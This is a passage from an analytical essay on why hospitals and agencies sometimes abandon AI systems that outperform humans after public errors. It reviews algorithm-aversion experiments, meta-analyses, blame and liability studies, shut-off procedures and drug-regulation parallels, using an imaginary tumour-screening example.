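| Full withdrawal for a year | 800 more | Loses the benefit in every case, including those the failure did not concern |

When nobody yet knows the cause of an error, a short pause does little harm and protects against a repeat. The pause should have a deadline for deciding whether to restart the system, because a fixed restart date would tempt the developer to cut the investigation short.

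Restricting the conditions in which an AI system operates is the best choice when investigators can say where the fault occurs, but regulators have sometimes lacked the legal power to do this. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces powers to limit a robotaxi company's fleet size, and where, how fast and in what weather its cars can drive, when public safety requires it. The department finalised these rules on April 28, 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules also require companies to report miles travelled, which are needed to calculate an error rate.

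A recall suits a defect that engineers have identified and can test for. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital departments keep a plan for returning to the previous version and, where a change warrants it, revalidate the software before switching it back on. It also sets a warning threshold below the stop threshold, so a modest decline leads to an investigation and only a threat to safety leads to a suspension.

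Added human review reassures the public most easily, but it is expensive and its benefit is uncertain. WellSpan, an American health system, has an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a person reviews every interaction before the system gains more autonomy. Such review also provides evidence, so it is more useful early in a system's life than as a permanent safeguard.

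Withdrawing a system entirely is right when its method is wrong, as with income averaging, or when the human process is safer in nearly every case. Even then, switching off the software may not end the harm. MiDAS's unreviewed fraud findings date from before August 2015, but Bridge Michigan found that the state was still taking a quarter of one Ford worker's pay in early 2017, days after a federal judge had ordered it to suspend collection.

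### Shut-off procedures in hospitals

Some American hospitals now plan how to shut off an AI tool before they start using it. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports this practice at Parkview Health and others. An earlier article from the same publisher, Becker's, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), describes how UCHealth in Colorado uses AI agents for tasks such as scheduling and documentation. The agents cannot order treatment, all their activity is logged, and they can be shut off immediately.

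Being able to shut off an AI tool is useful only if the hospital has decided when to do it and what happens next. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals define safety thresholds before launch, along with a plan to pause or disable the tool and a substitute workflow so that care continues. Planning the substitute workflow is a good time to measure how safe it is.

The published triggers mostly do not address this question. Joyce and colleagues include a comparison with human decisions, "when applicable", when a hospital first validates a tool, but not in the thresholds for pausing it. Yale New Haven Health lets administrative models run on their own once they exceed benchmark thresholds, but it is unclear from the article whether those benchmarks are based on staff performance. For AI that directly guides orthopaedic treatment in a study, *A practical guide to the implementation of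 AI in orthopaedic research* lists a confirmed adverse event among the criteria for suspension. That is a reasonable precaution in a small trial, but it would shut down the AI in the imaginary screening programme within a day or so.

A threshold based on a tool's own past performance can lead an institution to stop using a tool that is still better than its staff, or to keep one that has become worse. Suppose a screening AI's misses rise from 12 to 16 per 10,000 scans and trigger an alarm. If human readers miss 20 per 10,000, switching the AI off for a year would cause 400 additional misses at a volume of one million scans. But if the hospital had set the limit at 25, the AI could become worse than the staff without triggering an alarm. A better design would set an investigation threshold near the tool's usual rate and a stop threshold near the human rate. A hospital might still stop earlier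 if the rate was climbing quickly, since next month's figure could exceed 20.

Parkview's Hasan Ahmad offers a partial model in SeamlessMD's *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*. He wants every tool to have an owner and numbers that define success and failure before it goes live, and monitoring that doesn't wait for complaints. Parkview requires evidence that new alerts in its patient-record system change a chosen measure of care, and it retires those that still aren't working after 90 days. This implies a comparison with care before the alert, which is close to a human baseline.

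Ahmad's experience also suggests that hospitals are not quick to abandon software. He says that nobody gets into trouble over an alert that fires too often, but everyone imagines the worst outcome when they consider turning one off. One alert fired 94,000 times in six months, and clinicians acted on 1% of the warnings.

Few tools have the monitoring that a threshold requires. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. According to *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), hospital leaders who met in Los Angeles in July 2026 said that committees examine a tool carefully before launch, but few hospitals have the money or staff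 to keep checking it. A hospital without such checks will probably learn of a fault from a complaint or a news report, and will have no error rate for the tool or its staff to compare it with.

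## How people respond when they see an algorithm err

If a hospital has no error rate, its response to an AI mistake will depend largely on how its managers, staff and patients react to the mistake itself. Psychologists have studied such reactions in hundreds of experiments. Most ask individuals to choose a forecaster or rate a description of one, and very few follow an organisation that already relies on a system.

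### The forecasting experiments

The original paper on algorithm aversion describes five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people at a university laboratory to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates on a combined measure of grades, reputation and career success. They learned that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same facts.

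The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each student had really done. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the real results. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, with one choice covering all ten. They earned one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

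Collins, in *An example data analysis*, reproduced the result from the public data. The confidence ratings in the table come from the original paper.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 2.60 |
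| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model make forecasts reduced the share of people who chose it from 64% to 24%. Seeing their own forecasts, which had larger errors than the model's, had little effect on their choice.

Participants would have earned more by using the model's forecasts, $1.78 on average against $1.38 with their own. The model missed the true percentile by 22 points on average, and participants missed it by 27. If the people who chose each option were typical forecasters, the average error was about 23.7 points among those who had not watched the model and 25.5 among those who had, an increase of about 1.8 points, or 8%. This is much less than the gap between the model and the participants, because many people would have made the same choice either way. An institution that reverts to human judgment does so for every case, so its average error rises by the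 full gap.

The pattern held when the researchers changed the task and the human alternative. In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The effect was much weaker than in the admissions task. In the smaller experiment it was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model beat them, and the researchers ran the larger one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and watching the model again made them less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human forecast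 saw the model do better.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. Participants with no practice guessed that the model would land within five percentiles 47% of the time, and those who had watched it guessed 28%. The true figure, judging by the bonuses, was about 18%, so watching the model brought an inflated expectation closer to the truth. But people also overrated themselves. With no practice they guessed 37% for their own forecasts, when the true figure was about 14%, and practice lowered the guess only to 27%. Participants who saw both forecasters thought the model hit the target more often than they did (37% against 32%), yet 77% of them had bet on themselves. So a mistaken belief about which forecaster was more accurate can't explain their choice.

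Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants rated the model as more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction, so a belief that only a human could get a forecast exactly right does not explain why people pick the human. Participants did think that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In later work with Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst suggests that people will accept more very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. That preference may be reasonable in a forecasting game, but it makes little sense in driving, where an exceptionally good drive does not make up for a crash.

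None of the five experiments tested how people respond when they see one error and none of the correct results, as when they read that an AI missed a tumour. Everyone who watched the model saw 10 or 15 forecasts with the true answers, so they had a record, even if they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Blatant mistakes

In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*) found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make blatant mistakes, which they define as mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot reduced reliance less, both for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. Increasing participants' expertise weakened the reaction to blatant mistakes.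 One experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes partly caused the aversion in that study too.

This matters for safety because the most obvious mistakes need not be the most harmful. In the imaginary screening programme, the AI misses 12 tumours per 10,000 scans and people miss 20. Suppose that all the missed tumours are equally dangerous, and that a patient's relative could spot 3 of the AI's misses on the image but only 1 of the people's. Patients are better off with the AI, even though they will hear of three times as many embarrassing errors from it.

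Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that participants avoided a person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm, which weakens the claim that people hold machines to a double standard. But the same reaction can have very different results. If a hospital stops sending scans to a radiologist who missed an obvious tumour, other radiologists read them, and the hospital may well be better off. If it stops using an AI that missed the same tumour, it loses that method of reading for every scan.

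Today's AI systems may be especially prone to blatant errors, because they can fail at things people find easy while doing well at things people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how users react to such errors. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

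More errors led to lower bids, averaging 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25). This fits the finding about blatant mistakes, because participants learned of every failure, so an error on a hard diagram was about as easy to notice as an error on an easy one. People's response seems to depend on whether they can see that an answer is wrong.

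For a user who expects the tool to keep succeeding at the rate it has shown, the chance to use it is worth about 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but participants' bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants also undervalued the reliable tool, though some of the shortfall may reflect doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions. This pattern differs from the sudden rejection in the admissions task, possibly because participants saw a summary of the tool's results, including the percentage of errors, before they bid.

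In a laboratory experiment reported in *When it really matters* (2026), people became less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was particularly important, even if the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert. If that result holds outside the laboratory, people are most reluctant to use better algorithms for the decisions where avoiding them does the most harm.

### From one failure to other systems

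A failure can also damage trust in unrelated systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. (Preregistering means recording the research plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.) Participants learned about a government failure, by either an algorithm or an official, in areas such as unemployment benefits, disability benefits and fraud detection. Some experiments used real news articles. Participants then judged how likely another algorithm, or another official, was to fail as well.

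People generalised from one algorithm to another more than from one official to another. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. When asked how far they belonged to the same group as various agents, participants gave humans an average of 5.3 out of 7 and algorithms 1.9. If all algorithms seem alike, people may treat one bad algorithm as evidence about the rest. The researchers report that their tests supported this explanation. They also argue that the effect can make people less willing to apply for public services, a harm separate from any the algorithm itself causes.

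When people generalise their distrust from one AI system to others, the harm from reversion can extend well beyond the system that failed. Suppose that one region switches off its screening AI after a missed tumour, and a neighbouring region of the same size switches off a different product that has had no such failure. The number of extra missed tumours doubles, and half of them result from the reaction to an error that the second product did not make.

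Longoni and colleagues argue that one AI system's failure is usually weak evidence about another, because agencies buy systems from many contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to resemble each other. But two agencies may license the same underlying model, or two vendors may train on the same skewed records. In those cases a failure in one system is some evidence about the other, and officials are right to check. It helps to ask what the two systems share, which an official can usually find out faster than an error rate.

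Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people responded less harshly to a company's harmful error when an algorithm had caused it than when a person had (described in the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad*, 2021). However, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people judge algorithmic errors more harshly than identical human ones.

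Much of the disagreement among studies comes from their asking different questions. Longoni and colleagues distinguish research on reliance, which asks whether people would use the forecaster again, from research on moral judgment, which asks how wrong the act was. After bad advice, people reduce their reliance on an algorithm more than on a person. Yet they are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, and they consider harm to pedestrians more permissible when the car is automated than when a person is driving. These findings are compatible because someone can think nobody acted immorally and still refuse to ride in the car. An institution's return to a human process depends mainly on reliance, although blame affects institutions in other ways.

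### What the meta-analyses find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies by putting them on a common scale. The usual scale is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In this literature, a negative d means that people preferred the human. If d is −0.2 and the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI will be lower than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. At −0.5 the figure is 64%, and at −0.8 it is 71%.

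*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, where a negative value means people preferred the human. The 95% confidence interval for that average is narrow, from −0.29 to −0.14. The prediction interval, which shows where the result of a new study is likely to fall, is much wider. It runs from a very strong preference for the human (−1.20) to a strong preference for the AI (0.78). Assuming a bell curve again, people would prefer the AI in about a third of settings. The average is therefore a poor forecast of how one hospital's patients will react to one product.

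The most relevant breakdown is by how the AI's performance compared with the human's:

| Performance of the AI relative to the human | Effect sizes | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 35 | −0.11 (not statistically significant) |
| Equal | 102 | −0.23 |
| Worse | 28 | −0.53 |
| Not specified | 275 | not estimated |

In the studies, people show a modest aversion to AI that performs as well as humans. When the AI performs better, the average effect is close to zero, though with only 35 results the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.1. People reject AI most strongly when it performs worse than humans. In most of the studies, participants had no information on whether the AI or the human performed better, so Sunstein and Gaffe would leave open whether participants were wrong to prefer the human.

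People also compare the AI with a particular alternative. On average, they responded less favorably to the AI than to an expert (d = −0.27), but about equally to the AI and a non-expert (d = 0.01). This suggests that public resistance to an AI may depend on who people imagine would replace it. A patient may prefer a human reader because they picture a leading specialist, when the scan would actually go to whoever was on duty.

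Aversion was also stronger in legal and public safety settings (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40) than in healthcare (−0.19) or business operations (−0.12). The estimate for transport is the largest (−0.80), but it is based on only seven effect sizes and could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −1.5. Public agencies in law and welfare use AI on people who have little choice, so the stronger aversion in those fields may reflect objections to the process as well as doubts about accuracy.

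Aversion has weakened over time. The average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those since 2020, and in the recent studies people's judgments of how competent the AI was showed no aversion (0.02). The studies end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about reactions to today's much more capable systems. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed experimental economics from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that the evidence challenges simple accounts of aversion.

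*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another large meta-analysis, covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and offers an explanation for the spread. Qin and colleagues argue that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task requires attention to the individual. People preferred the AI when they saw it as more capable and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27), and preferred the human in all other cases (d = −0.50). Detecting a fault in a machine part would fall in the first group, but deciding whether a child is safe at home probably would not.

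This account suggests that a public failure may change people's view of what the AI can do, and so move the system from a group they like to one they dislike. It also suggests that publishing error rates would help more in tasks where capability is the only concern, since better statistics won't satisfy someone who thinks a person should make the decision. Qin and colleagues did not test either of these inferences.

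The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to them (−0.83, from only 13 effect sizes), whereas Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in physical robots than in invisible algorithms. The literature therefore gives no reliable prediction of how people will respond to robotaxis.

None of these meta-analyses isolates the effect of having seen an error. Li and colleagues compare seven recent ones, including their own, and seeing an error is not a key variable in any of them. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* does not list it among the factors tested either, even though the studies that Qin and colleagues combined include the original algorithm aversion experiments and others on erring algorithms. The averages mix people who watched an algorithm fail with a larger number who only read that an algorithm existed.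 The claim that visible errors cause people to abandon good algorithms therefore rests on individual experiments, which find effects in the same direction but of widely different sizes.

### Reducing aversion

Giving people a little control over an algorithm makes them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a math test. Participants could choose to use a model they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

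In a second experiment, with 816 online participants, people chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. People who could adjust the forecasts did not use the full allowance. When the limit was 2 percentiles, they changed forecasts by an average of 1.3. They also made smaller errors than the people with no control, because more of them used the model.

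In a third experiment, participants learned how well they had done and then completed a second round. People who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more inclined to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. Limiting the adjustments led to better performance in the second round than allowing complete freedom.

An institution under pressure to withdraw a system after an error could instead give staff a limited right to adjust its outputs. This could keep staff willing to use the system without letting them overrule most of its correct answers, as unlimited human review can. It works best for outputs on a scale, such as a risk score or a predicted waiting time. A scan reader deciding whether there is a tumour can't make a small adjustment, so a limit on the number of reversals would fit that task better, like the experimental condition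 in which people could overrule half of the forecasts. But a reader who reached the limit would have to accept results they believed were wrong, and few hospitals would tolerate that.

People seem to like limits on an AI system's autonomy, whether or not they adjust the system themselves. In the studies that Zehnle and colleagues combined, the average effect was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, where negative values mean a preference for the human.

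Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms. The average effect was real but small, at 0.23, about the same size as the average aversion in the studies that Zehnle and colleagues combined. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of simple measures, such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful or presenting the task as more objective.

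People's reactions also depend on whether the algorithm can improve. Longoni and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than on a person unless the algorithm could learn. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) also focuses on learning from mistakes. These findings fit the belief among participants in the admissions task that people learn from their errors and models don't. Developers may therefore be able to regain some reliance by showing that a repair has eliminated a fault, provided that the repair works.

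Most of these measures would raise people's reliance on a bad system as readily as on a good one. Telling staff how many colleagues like a tool doesn't help them judge whether it is safer than they are. A credible comparison with the human error rate is the measure that would help in both cases, and it would sometimes show that the system's critics were right.

### Trusting a system too much

Some people who say they distrust AI also show the opposite tendency, automation bias. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports a study in which teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh grade when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person. Survey answers about AI can therefore be a poor guide to how people use its output.

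Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both tendencies in one task. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or younger, from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

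In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures include the rounds in which the AI was right, which were about half of the total. Counting only the rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting for other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, but whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

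The researchers attribute some of the gap between the cadets and the public to military education, but the comparison has weaknesses. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become far more familiar. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it.

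Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures need caution because the researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. The cadet analysis covers 516 rounds, and cadets had AI advice in only about 520 easier rounds, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept the correct answer in such a round would count as rejecting good advice. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but the problem looks larger than that, and the 44% is probably much too high.

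Rejecting correct output can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Automation bias may make a reversion more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A very reliable AI could therefore lead staff to stop checking its output, so that its rare blatant mistakes, the kind that most reduce trust, reach patients or passengers. The institution would then be reacting to a failure of both the software and the people meant to check it. Withdrawing the software would end that combination, but so would giving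 reviewers a better reason to stay alert, such as planted test cases.

### From individuals to institutions

The experiments differ greatly from decisions made by a hospital board or a transport department. Of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues combined, 21 (about 5%) came from field settings, and 90% used only text to present the AI. Real money depended on the participant's answer in 12%, and researchers measured behaviour rather than opinions or intentions in 15%. Typically, a participant reads a short description of a doctor or an algorithm and rates it.

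Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the detailed figures only partly support this. The average effect was −0.16 when the choice affected participants' pay and −0.22 when it did not. It was −0.14 for behaviour and −0.23 for other measures. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The few field results average −0.25, slightly more negative than the rest.

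Almost all of the experiments also concern adoption. Participants decide whether to use an algorithm for a task nobody has yet given it, and can usually go back to their own judgment without penalty. An institution that reverts has been using the system for some time, its staff may have lost practice at the old method, and its decision-makers must consider contracts and procedures. Some of this should favour keeping the system. But a manager who decides on behalf of thousands of patients may fear blame more than a participant fears losing a dollar.

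MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes rare evidence from inside a company. Employees deciding how to allocate products overruled recommendations from an algorithm they could understand more often than those from an opaque one. They could examine how the understandable algorithm worked and thought they saw problems. They accepted the opaque one partly because they knew that colleagues had developed and tested it. Explaining a system more fully, which agencies often promise after a public error, may therefore lead staff to override it more. Whether that is good depends on whether the staff are right when they overrule it.

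## Why an institution may drop a system that performs better

An official who switches off a hospital's AI loses almost nothing when patients fare worse, unlike a volunteer in a forecasting experiment, who bears the consequences of a worse choice. But the same official may face reporters, lawsuits or a hostile hearing if an AI error becomes public. So a manager who fully trusts an algorithm may still withdraw it because they expect other people to be angry. Sunstein and Gaffe expect agencies that use algorithms to meet serious public resistance, but surveys of individuals do not predict how many agencies will give in to it.

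Most explanations of why they give way rest on laboratory experiments or theory. The best field evidence comes from the regulation of medicines.

### Unequal blame

In the imaginary screening programme, people miss 20 tumours per 10,000 scans and the AI misses 12. Suppose that the programme's manager wants only to avoid blame, and that the public blames the manager by an amount H for each human miss and A for each AI miss. The expected blame per 10,000 scans is 20 × H with human readers and 12 × A with the AI. The manager withdraws the AI when

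A / H > 20 / 12, or about 1.7

A manager who gets twice as much blame for an AI miss as for a human one therefore returns to the human process, which leads to 800 extra misses a year. If an AI miss brings three times as much blame, the manager will keep the AI only if it misses fewer than 6.7 tumours per 10,000 scans. The manager would drop one that missed 8, even though it would prevent 1,200 misses a year. A system with a tenth of the human error rate would be kept at any blame ratio below 10, so unequal blame mainly threatens systems that are moderately better than people.

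Two things can push the ratio up even if the public treats human and AI errors alike. First, people can only blame a manager for errors they notice. If a relative could spot three of the AI's misses for every one of the staff's, the manager gets three times as much blame for the AI's misses. Second, when a radiologist misses a tumour, the complaint names the radiologist, but when the AI misses one, the nearest person to blame is whoever bought it.

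Most managers also care about patients. Suppose a manager gives the harm from each missed tumour a weight of w, on a scale where the blame for a human miss is 1 and the blame for an AI miss is 3. The total is then 12 × (w + 3) for the AI and 20 × (w + 1) for the human readers, so the manager keeps the AI if w is above 2. This is only a model, and it can't predict anything until someone measures the blame ratio for real officials.

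### Liability

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies, published in 2026 by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, of how the public reacts when a hospital's care injures a patient. In one, participants learned that the injury involved an AI, a human doctor or both. They held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to sue, when an AI was involved. The other study compared three ways for the doctor and the AI to work together: the AI did the main task with light supervision, the AI went first and the doctor reviewed its output, or the doctor used the AI's input while forming an independent judgment. Participants assigned the hospital significantly less responsibility, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor formed an independent judgment. The Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, where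 some of the researchers work, stresses that the doctor's involvement had to look meaningful.

The direction of the results fits the blame model, but participants judged one injury without knowing how many injuries each process causes, and saying that one would sue is much easier than suing. The second study also suggests a way to reduce blame that does less harm than reversion. If the collaboration performed like the checking reader in the screening example, with 14 misses per 10,000, the hospital would gain public tolerance with 200 extra misses a year, instead of the 800 that reversion would cause.

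Doctors face a different problem. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain of a stroke patient. What the jurors heard about the AI changed their verdicts:

| What jurors heard | Share siding with the patient |
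|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI had also missed it, and some of its all-clear results are known to be wrong | 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | 73% |

In the other case, a missed lung cancer, the share was 79% when the AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

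Radiologists have less reason to want the AI gone once the number of missed tumours is counted along with the odds of losing in court. Of the 14 tumours that the checking reader misses, the AI also missed 9 and correctly flagged 5. If every miss went to court with the odds in the table, the checking reader would lose about 8 cases (9 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.73). A reader with no AI would miss 20 tumours and lose about 11 cases (20 × 0.56). The AI leaves the reader better off unless misses that it had flagged are more than about 1.8 times as likely to reach court as other misses. That is possible, because the flag stays in the record, where a lawyer can find it.

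Hospitals can also reduce the penalty by having radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, though the second reading adds work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered the same missed bleed. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI, which is close to the result with no AI at all.

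Agreeing with the AI appears to protect doctors from lawsuits. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* covers a survey in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor's decision to accept or reject an AI's advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow such advice, even when it is to use a non-standard treatment, are probably safer than many of them think. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* extended the test to German physicians and laypeople, using the case of a fictional cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. Once a hospital has an AI, fear of lawsuits may therefore push its doctors to accept the AI's output and cause needless follow-up scans.

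In *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, Xiao (2026) models physicians who choose between quickly confirming an AI's advice and making their own diagnosis. They abandon the AI once they bear more than 60% of the cost of errors. But Xiao assumes that confirming the AI's advice is less accurate, right 90% of the time against 95% for the physicians' own diagnoses. If it were right 97% of the time, physicians in the model would keep using the AI whatever their share, because it would save them both effort and lawsuits. They would then abandon it only if each AI error cost them more than an error of their own, about 3.3 times as much at a 60% share. A ratio of 1.7 would offset the AI's lower error rate, and the rest would be needed to offset the effort it saves.

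Liability therefore seems a fairly weak reason for a hospital to drop a better system. It may be a stronger reason never to buy one. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) warn that uncertainty over who will be responsible may discourage adoption, and that some lawyers give healthcare organisations dire advice. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. Hospitals, which decide whether to withdraw a system, may therefore carry less of the risk than doctors, who have no say. All this evidence comes from hypothetical cases, and courts have set few precedents.

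### Regulators and harm that nobody can trace

A regulator can err by allowing something harmful or by withholding something useful. When an approved drug injures people, doctors can often trace the injuries to the drug and to the officials who approved it. People who die waiting for an unapproved drug are counted as victims of their disease. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long argued that this difference makes the agency too slow. In 1974, Commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he could not find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered human insulin, later recalled that his supervisor balked at signing the approval after only four months because the speed would look bad if anything went wrong.

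Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) examined a 1962 law that required manufacturers to prove that drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, and Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

Officials also respond to the harm of withholding something useful when the people harmed can speak up. Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with richer patient organisations and more press coverage (*Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, 2002). The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab came off the American market in February 2005, after a rare brain infection appeared among trial patients. Patients who wanted it back testified at a public hearing,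 and the FDA let it return to the market in June 2006 with restrictions.

Those patients knew which drug they had lost. People harmed when an institution returns to a worse human process rarely know what they have lost, so the argument may apply more strongly to AI systems than to drugs.

### Named victims and public alarm

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that people will send money for an operation on one little girl but ignore a tax cut that causes a few more deaths in hospitals. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested this idea with people who could donate up to five dollars. They gave an average of $2.38 to a named, hungry girl and $1.14 in response to statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman found no such difference when they repeated the study with a much larger sample in 2023, so the effect is a weak basis for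 a theory of institutions.

This explanation also fits reversion imperfectly, because the victims of human error are identifiable too. Any patient whose tumour the staff missed could appear on the news, though few people would think to blame the manager who withdrew the AI.

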